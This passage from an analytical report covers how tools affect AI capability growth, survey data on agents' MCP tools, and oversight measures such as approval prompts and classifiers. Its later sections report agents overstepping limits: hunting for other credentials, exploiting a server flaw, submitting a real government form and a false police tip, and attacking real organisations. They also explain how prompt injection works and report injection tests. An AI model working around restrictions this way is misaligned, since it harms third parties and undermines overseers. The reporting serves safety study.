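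The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The lack of tools may explain why this result differs from the others, but Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration. Epoch AI also notes that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

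The timing of the April 2024 acceleration doesn't suggest that tools were the main cause. OpenAI released function calling ten months earlier, and Anthropic released MCP seven months later. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, and to the heavier reinforcement learning and greater computation per answer that came at about the same time. However, models also learn to use tools well through reinforcement learning, so part of the benefit attributed to reasoning models may come from tools.

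A second acceleration, in 2026, is even harder to credit to tool calls because it appears in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Giving a finished model a browser or an interpreter can't change this number. OpenAI published the loss for 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this unlikely.

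### Do new models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Davidson and colleagues expected enhancements to remain a source of growth. They thought some methods, such as taking the most common of many answers, would probably give only one-time gains. But models could learn to use more kinds of tools and get more practice with them, and researchers had repeatedly improved on earlier agent scaffolds. If a new fivefold gain arrived every two years and the gains multiplied, they would contribute growth of about 2.2 times per year. Davidson and colleagues doubted that gains on the same task would multiply this way, and had too little data to check.

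The opposing argument is that a scaffold provides an improvement early, but the advantage disappears when a better model can do the same thing without it. Tool search, for example, made Claude Opus 4 much more accurate at picking tools, helped Opus 4.5 less and made no difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy.

Absorption can also lead to further growth. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, for which Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about nine on some tests. GPT-4 was good at it, and OpenAI then developed the ability through training to produce reasoning models. The prompt lost most of its value, but reasoning models improved faster than their predecessors.

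A model can absorb some of the gains from tools by learning to plan, check its work or choose from a long list of tools. It will still need tools to get tomorrow's prices or send a payment, so those benefits last, but a lasting benefit doesn't by itself make capabilities grow faster. More tools of the same kind may also add little, as Mak and colleagues found with agents that already had a shell. Connecting a model to a new kind of service can make new work possible, but few capability tests would detect this.

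### Do better models gain more from the same tools?

Tools could also raise the rate of growth without any new tools appearing, if stronger models use the existing ones better. Let E be a model's effective training compute, meaning its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training. If the gain from tools grows in proportion to E^β, the combined system grows as

E × E^β = E^(1+β)

Suppose the gain from tools keeps growing as the model improves, doubling whenever E rises a hundredfold. Then β is about 0.15, and a model that would improve sixfold a year without tools improves about 7.9-fold with them.

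Results from small models support this argument. The smallest versions of Toolformer gained little from most of their tools, and some small models do worse with tools than without them. A model needs some skill before tools help. Above that level, the gains from tools depend much less regularly on skill. In the desktop tests by Jia and colleagues, tools helped Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than Claude 4 Sonnet, which had started well ahead.

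The answer can depend on the choice of scale. On BenchCAD, Claude Fable 5.2 gained half as many points from tools as the best earlier Claude model, but about the same share of the points it had missed without them. On the logit scale that Gundlach and colleagues use, its gain was about a quarter smaller, at 0.49 compared with 0.66 for the earlier model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the pace of AI progress need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Compute-equivalent gain avoids some of this difficulty because it ranks gains by how much compute it would take to match them, but a fivefold increase in compute is not necessarily equally useful at every level.

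### Agents that help build AI

The strongest claim for a faster rate is that agents with tools speed up the research that produces the next models. METR studied this inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. The comparison period starts around the time of Epoch AI's 2024 break, so this acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

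Mowshowitz concedes that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in the level of capability at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of growth. Data from unreleased models make that explanation less plausible and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, however, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki credits the company's faster fall in pretraining loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. The two accounts concern different companies and different measures, so both could be right.

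Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's study, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and researchers also need computing power for their experiments. As a simplified example, if engineering takes 40% of the time needed for an advance and nothing else speeds up, the work takes 0.4/1.6 + 0.6 = 0.85 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.18.

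Agents need tools to do this work, because they have to edit code, run experiments and read the results. The feedback loop therefore requires tools, but improvements in the models could speed it up while the tools stay the same. Agents that save their own tools or rewrite their own scaffolds have had mixed results so far in experiments by Mak and colleagues and by Xu.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how fast capabilities are growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks AI completed inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than projections from METR's tests. Naam suspects that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

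### How much capability do existing models leave unused?

Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent capabilities, which developers then draw out through prompting and further training. On this view, a new scaffold or tool often reveals what a model could already do. If a model had many unused capabilities, sudden gains would be possible without a new model. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues propose a safety margin when companies test models before release.

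Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's post in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. His comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index shows how much pretraining loss leaves out. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post.

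| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but score 130 and 140. If models have a large reserve of latent ability, GPT-4o may already have had most of o3's ability. GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, would then have had even more left to draw out.

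But the same numbers also fit the view that reinforcement learning creates new ability. The experiments on small models favour the idea of a reserve, since training mostly made rare successes common. Still, a correct answer that appears once in dozens of attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so for practical purposes the training did add capability. The reserve can also include only skill, such as skill at searching, and not the pages a model finds, which were never in its weights.

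Better training methods can also refill the reserve. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing. "Algorithms" covers everything from pretraining methods to practice with tools, so the statement doesn't show how much tools contributed.

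### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would test several generations of models with several generations of tools and scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same spending limit. The four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Tools are a lasting source of growth | A fixed 2023 model keeps improving as it gets each later year's tools |
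| New models absorb the gains | A fixed scaffold helps each new model less |
| Models and tools multiply each other | A fixed set of tools helps each new model more |
| Agents create a feedback loop | Research speeds up as agents do more of it, and slows where they do less |

More than one could be true. A scaffold's planning prompts might lose value while its code interpreter gains value, so the experiment should add and remove these parts separately. Researchers would also have to choose the tasks and the scale in advance, because the BenchCAD scores support different conclusions on different scales. To calculate compute-equivalent gains properly, they would need models from one family, trained efficiently at several sizes. Few groups outside the large companies can afford that training.

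AI companies could supply some of the data cheaply by rerunning old models whenever they release a new scaffold and publishing the scores with and without tools. The feedback loop is harder to study from outside because the evidence is records of how long research projects take with and without agents. METR had access to such evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the loop.

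## What are deployed models using tools to do?

Benchmarks measure what a model can do with the tools a researcher gives it, but in ordinary use people choose the tools and tasks. The largest public survey of their tools is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published on MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026.

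Stein wanted to measure the action space of agents, which is the set of things their tools let them do in the world. A model that can read a bank account but has no payment tool can't send money, however capable it is. Autonomy is separate, because it depends on how often the scaffold makes the agent wait for a person.

To find the tools, Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from another user, then added entries from Smithery, a registry of servers. Of the 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were real servers with clearly described tools.

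### Perception, reasoning and action

Stein sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Stein also distinguished narrow tools, which give access to one defined service, from general tools, which give access to a whole environment, such as the web or a computer's desktop. The table gives Stein's examples.

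| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools from their names and descriptions. To check its work, Stein had 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 items each, without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether it was narrow or general. Agreement among the labellers themselves was 0.7 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the figures for general tools are less reliable.

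Stein estimated the stakes of a tool from the job it supports. He used Claude to match each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O\*NET also scores occupations from 0 to 100, based on surveys of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Stein counted scores above 75 as high stakes and those from 50 to 75 as medium. The measure is rough because each tool gets the score of the whole occupation. Stein found that medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

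### How downloads stand in for use

Nobody outside the companies can see every tool call, so Stein used downloads from NPM and PyPI, the two main registries programmers install software from, as a proxy for use. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures.

The figures are based on installations of servers, and Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server has two tools that read files and six that change them. One installation then counts as two uses of perception tools and six of action tools, even if the agent only reads files. A server with many tools therefore adds more to the totals per installation than a server with few.

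In the data, the 13 most popular servers on NPM account for 79% of downloads there, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably shift the results.

Stein's download figures miss many real uses, including tools that companies build for themselves, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors inside Claude and ChatGPT. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. They can still be an early sign of what will reach other users. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

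### From reading to acting

The number of public tools grew 36-fold from about 4,900 between January 2025 and February 2026. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as measured by downloads. Among servers from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. The early growth came from tools for particular programs and services, and the later growth came mainly from general tools that control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General tools as a whole grew from 41% to 50% of downloads.

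| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General, of any class | 14.3% | 45.4% |

These shares cover the whole period, but recent months dominate because downloads grew so fast. Tools for acting get more downloads, even though developers publish more tools for reading. General servers stayed at about 21% of published servers throughout, so the growth of general tools reflects a change in what people download.

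Stein recorded each server's list of tools only once, so a tool that a developer added in mid-2025 counts from the day its server first appeared. If developers tended to add reading tools first and action tools later, the true share of action tools in 2024 was below 27% and the rise was larger than Stein reports.

"Action" is also a very broad class that includes editing a file, clicking a link and sending cryptocurrency. A download of a browser tool doesn't show whether the agent used it to read the news or make a purchase. Most action tools support medium-stakes tasks such as administering computer systems.

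### Payments

Finance is the main exception. Stein counted 47 servers that could carry out payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, notes a concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions may be irreversible. The Bank of England worked with the institute on this monitoring.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, slightly less than the number of tools overall, so these counts are no evidence that developers were turning towards finance in particular. Stein also reports that high-stakes financial jobs have more action tools than the general relationship between stakes and tools would predict. But that relationship explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so departing from it means little. The absolute number is better evidence. By early 2026, more than 1,500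 public servers let an agent move money.

How much money agents moved through payment servers is unknown. A payment server on a programmer's laptop may have made no payments or thousands.

### Tools that AI helps to write

The share of new servers showing signs that AI helped write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026. Stein looked for these signs in each project's first 30 days. They included a settings file for an AI coding tool and a line in the project's history crediting an AI as co-author. Claude Code was the most likely tool in 69% of these cases.

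The search for traces of AI use probably misses a good deal. Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects and it flagged 85, of which the search had found only 24. The two methods look for different things, since a programmer can write the code alone and have ChatGPT write the manual. A trace also doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because one mention of an AI tool in the project's history is enough to count.

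Stein points out that the growth of AI-written tools could eventually make public counts useless. There is no reason to publish a tool that an agent writes for one task and then discards.

### What agents actually call

AI companies can observe their models' tool calls directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's API in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up a few percent at most.

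Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. That is compatible with Stein's 65%, because an agent can undo most edits to a file. About 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement, but Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

The sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction. Anthropic could see the model request a trade but could not tell whether the trade was real, because the customer's software may have been running a simulation. A record of tool calls therefore does not always show whether an action took place.

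The most detailed public record of tool use, *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), covers only coding agents. It contains 28.5 million tool calls that agents made on popular public GitHub projects between May 2025 and September 2026, including sessions that failed. Nearly all came from GitHub's own Copilot agent. A session averaged 45.6 calls. About 40% of calls viewed, searched or edited files, 37% used the shell, and 14% handled setup and progress. Only 3.8% were operations on GitHub, such as commenting or reading a reported problem. Most calls therefore do work inside the agent's own temporary environment, and few produce anything another person sees.

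In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Stein reports that they found programming made up 58% of tokens and that tool calling had risen to about 15% by late 2025. The next table compares software's share across the sources, which define software work somewhat differently.

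| Measure | Share for software | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public MCP servers | 90% | Stein |
| Published MCP tools | 67% | Stein |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 58% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Tool calls through Anthropic's interface | nearly 50% | Anthropic |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30% | Perplexity data in Stein |

The sources agree that software is far ahead of any other field among developers, and Stein and Anthropic both find little use in finance. The sources disagree about the size of software's lead. Downloads probably exaggerate it, because programmers are the people who install servers on their own machines. On Smithery, which counts uses and includes remote servers, IT tools had a share of about 80%. Anthropic's figure may also be too high, because a coding agent makes dozens of calls per task and so counts for more in a sample of calls than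 an agent that finishes in two.

The rise from 27% to 65% that Stein reports is based only on downloads. The records of actual calls don't test it, because Anthropic doesn't divide its calls into reading and acting, and Richards and colleagues put viewing and editing a file in the same category.

### Agents outside software

Use began to spread beyond programmers in 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About a fifth were knowledge workers other than developers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. These workers mostly made documents such as reports and spreadsheets. Ong, Tambe and Chatterji (2026), two of whom work at OpenAI as well as at universities, also found that growth was fastest outside software development. In their data, the total number of active users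 rose more than fivefold in half a year.

In data from Richards and colleagues, daily sessions with the agent product Copilot peaked at about 3,000 in early April and fell to about 840 by September. Developers may have moved to other agents or to private projects, so a count from one product is a poor guide to the whole market.

People also hand over more of a task when they use an agent. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

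Stein's data end before the two best-known consumer agents appeared. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people had started using it. About a quarter used it on any given day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Shopping was the most common use, followed by personal productivity and connecting to services such as email and calendars.

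Reports of the same call differ on how much people spend. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* gives an average of $200 per purchase, while Asianet Newsable says somewhat more than a quarter of users make purchases averaging over $200. By either account, agents are completing sizable purchases for ordinary customers, which download counts and lists of available tools could not show.

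OpenAI has not published user numbers for Dots, its rival to Muse. It opened Dots to ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscribers in December. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers of all kinds, but that figure indicates only how many people might try a Dot. A Dot can now use more than 10,000 plugins and sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager. In the United States, subscribers can also let it pay through ChatGPT's Wallet. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester whose Dot found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

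## What can go wrong when a model acts through tools, and can people catch it?

The Dot that found a forgotten invoice sent it only after the user approved. If a chatbot drafts an invoice with the wrong amount, the user can correct or ignore it. An agent can make the same error and send the invoice without anyone having to read it and decide to act on it, so the client may pay the wrong amount.

The harm from a model's mistake depends largely on the tool. A model that confuses two dates might waste a search, make a booking that the user can cancel, or buy a ticket that the user can't return. Downloads of public tools have shifted from tools that read information towards tools that take actions, so more mistakes can now have lasting effects.

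### Mistakes, overreach and misuse

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else.

An agent overreaches when it understands the goal but goes beyond what the user allowed. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behaviour. One agent whose login failed partway through a task began searching the machine for other credentials. Overreach is hard to spot because each step looks like ordinary problem-solving. It also comes from a trait users often want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route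 when a user refuses permission. That helps if the user objected only to the route, but not if they objected to the action itself.

Some users cause harm deliberately. Hackers used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from four Mexican state agencies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). Asking the user for approval can't prevent such an attack, because the user is the attacker. Only the AI company's refusals and monitoring or the victim's own security can stop it.

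A model might also pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its post on auto mode that it was not seeing this in practice, though it checks every model it releases.

### Why hidden instructions can work

Prompt injection lets an outsider cause harm through an agent whose user means well. It is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to follow some parts and treat others as information, but nothing in the mechanism enforces this learned tendency. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can ensure that whatever a customer types in the name field is treated as a name and not run as a command.

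Suppose a customer's letter to a shop's AI refund agent includes a sentence telling the agent to approve the refund. A human clerk would see that the sentence is part of the letter and has no authority. A good model usually sees this too, but it has to work it out from the text every time. Reading tools bring in text written by strangers, and action tools let a model that is fooled carry out the instructions in that text. An attacker can do much less with an agent that can only read public pages and answer its user.

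Claude Code's auto mode has two layers of defence. Software scans each tool result before Claude reads it and adds a warning if the result seems to contain instructions. A separate model, the classifier, then checks Claude's next action. The classifier never sees the tool results, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several models. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% without it. Claude's resistance in this test therefore came mostly from the model itself rather than the extra checks. Anthropic commissioned the test,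 and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Trajectory Labs also used attacks tuned against an older Claude model, so the results don't show how well the newer ones would resist an attacker who keeps adapting to them.

### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

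Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to complete the calculation. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form.

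Other cases look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them.

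The best-known case is hard to classify. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

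Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change with further analysis. A person doing the same job would probably have known not to submit sample content to a murder inquiry, even without a rule against it.

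Anthropic discovered on 28 September that Claude had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days earlier, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". On the day Anthropic published its report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

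Anthropic stopped the test process that had produced the tip. It also extended its ban on live internet access from cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests to all internal evaluations, until it can confirm that its safeguards work. It moved some tests offline, dropped others, restricted Claude's web tools and began to fix or remove training environments that encourage workarounds. New automatic checks blocked every reported case when Anthropic tried them. Blocking known cases is a minimum requirement, and it is little evidence that the checks would stop an unfamiliar one.

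Anthropic's report does not measure how often agents behave this way. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which ordinary users also give agents.

### Limiting an agent's tools

The most certain safeguard is to not give the agent a tool at all. The agent then cannot use that tool even if it misreads a request or someone manipulates it, and nobody has to be watching to prevent it.

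But limiting an agent's tools can't stop it from misusing the ones it has. Haiku 4.5 needed to fill in forms for its test, and the police form worked like any other. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than the task required.

Broad tools are the hardest to limit. Mak and colleagues found that agents often do better with a shell, but an agent allowed to run any program can do nearly anything on the machine. Yet by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow every command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad because they allow any program in a language such as Python.

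A company can put the shell in a sandbox instead. This contains most accidents, but each new task may need access to another file, service or internet address, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

People are also poor at writing limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote their own rules with participants who approved actions one at a time. In the first 94 valid submissions, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a plausible range of 10 to 40 points. Participants who approved actions one at a time still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

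### Approval before each risky step

Human approval can stop an action that no general rule would forbid, such as sending an email to the wrong client. It works only if the person reads and understands the request.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in its earlier post. This doesn't prove that they approve without looking, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 out of 100 were harmless.

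A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

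Experienced users are more likely to let Claude Code act without asking for approval. In data that Anthropic published in February, about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with more than 40% of experienced users' sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people interrupt for many reasons, including to correct routine mistakes, and the figures don't show how many dangerous actions they stop. People were also less involved in complex tasks. On Anthropic's API, 67% of tool calls for the most complex tasks involved a person in some way, compared with 87% for the simplest.

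Reading an approval request carefully helps less when the request explains little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do (some reports had both problems). One short command looked routine but ran a script whose contents the user could not see.

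Even a clear description of an action may leave out the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, a request to email a spreadsheet to a supplier looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent added staff salaries to it ten steps earlier.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. However, a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later or how it persists after the plan fails.

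### How many approvals would one person face?

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. That is four hours per working day. Suppose the agent asks for approval once every two minutes, which is an assumption but fits Anthropic's statement that developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. The user then gets

4 × 30 = 120 requests a day, or 600 a week

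Reading one agent's requests properly takes an hour a day, at 30 seconds each. A user who runs five agents at once gets 600 requests a day, which take five hours to read. The agents run for only four hours, so the user has to skim the requests or keep the agents waiting.

A single agent produces 30,000 requests over 50 weeks. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, that makes 30 a year. The table uses the results of Anthropic's study, in which the classifier behind auto mode judged the same dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 89% of them.

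| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands stopped | Stopped in a year | Allowed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 13.6% | 4 | 26 |
| Person, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 |
| Classifier | 89% | 27 | 3 |

In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would also block about 120 harmless requests a year, bringing the total to about three blocks a week, which a person could review carefully.

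### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August, and in October began extending it to most Claude apps. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed.

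Adding human review to the classifier would have made little difference in the study. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The study used clearly dangerous commands, but real overreach is harder to recognise. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real examples. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

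Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. Anthropic, which produced all these figures, benefits when its agents can work without interruption, but that interest is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the controlled study.

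### Read-only and destructive labels

An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. A scaffold can then run read-only tools freely and ask the user before running destructive ones, which removes many pointless requests. Claude Code similarly skips this step for a fixed list of its own tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files.

Developers write the labels on their own tools, such as "read-only", so a careless or dishonest developer can mislabel a tool. MCP's specification therefore requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even a correctly labeled read-only tool can cause harm. For example, a tool that reads email changes nothing, but it can bring private information and a stranger's hidden instructions into the same context.

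Labels also describe a whole tool, but the risk often depends on the particular call. A shell can list files or delete them. Uploading code to a company's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks whether the destination is public or private before it allows an upload.

### Logs

People can use a log to reconstruct what happened and to spot patterns that no single approval request would show. But a log can prevent harm only if a person or program reads it in time, and the false tip sat in Anthropic's records for over two months.

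An earlier set of incidents shows a similar delay. Anthropic told Claude models that they were in simulated cybersecurity tests without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet, and some attacked real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. The false tip came five days before that review began, but it came from a different kind of test, and Anthropic did not find it until September.

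There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. Anthropic scanned 481 million in the wider search, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them. Software has to select which transcripts people review, and it may miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

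Software can also check calls as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks such calls before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, demanded that an authorised person always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, which is most useful when an alert comes early enough for that person to act.

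### Undoing the damage

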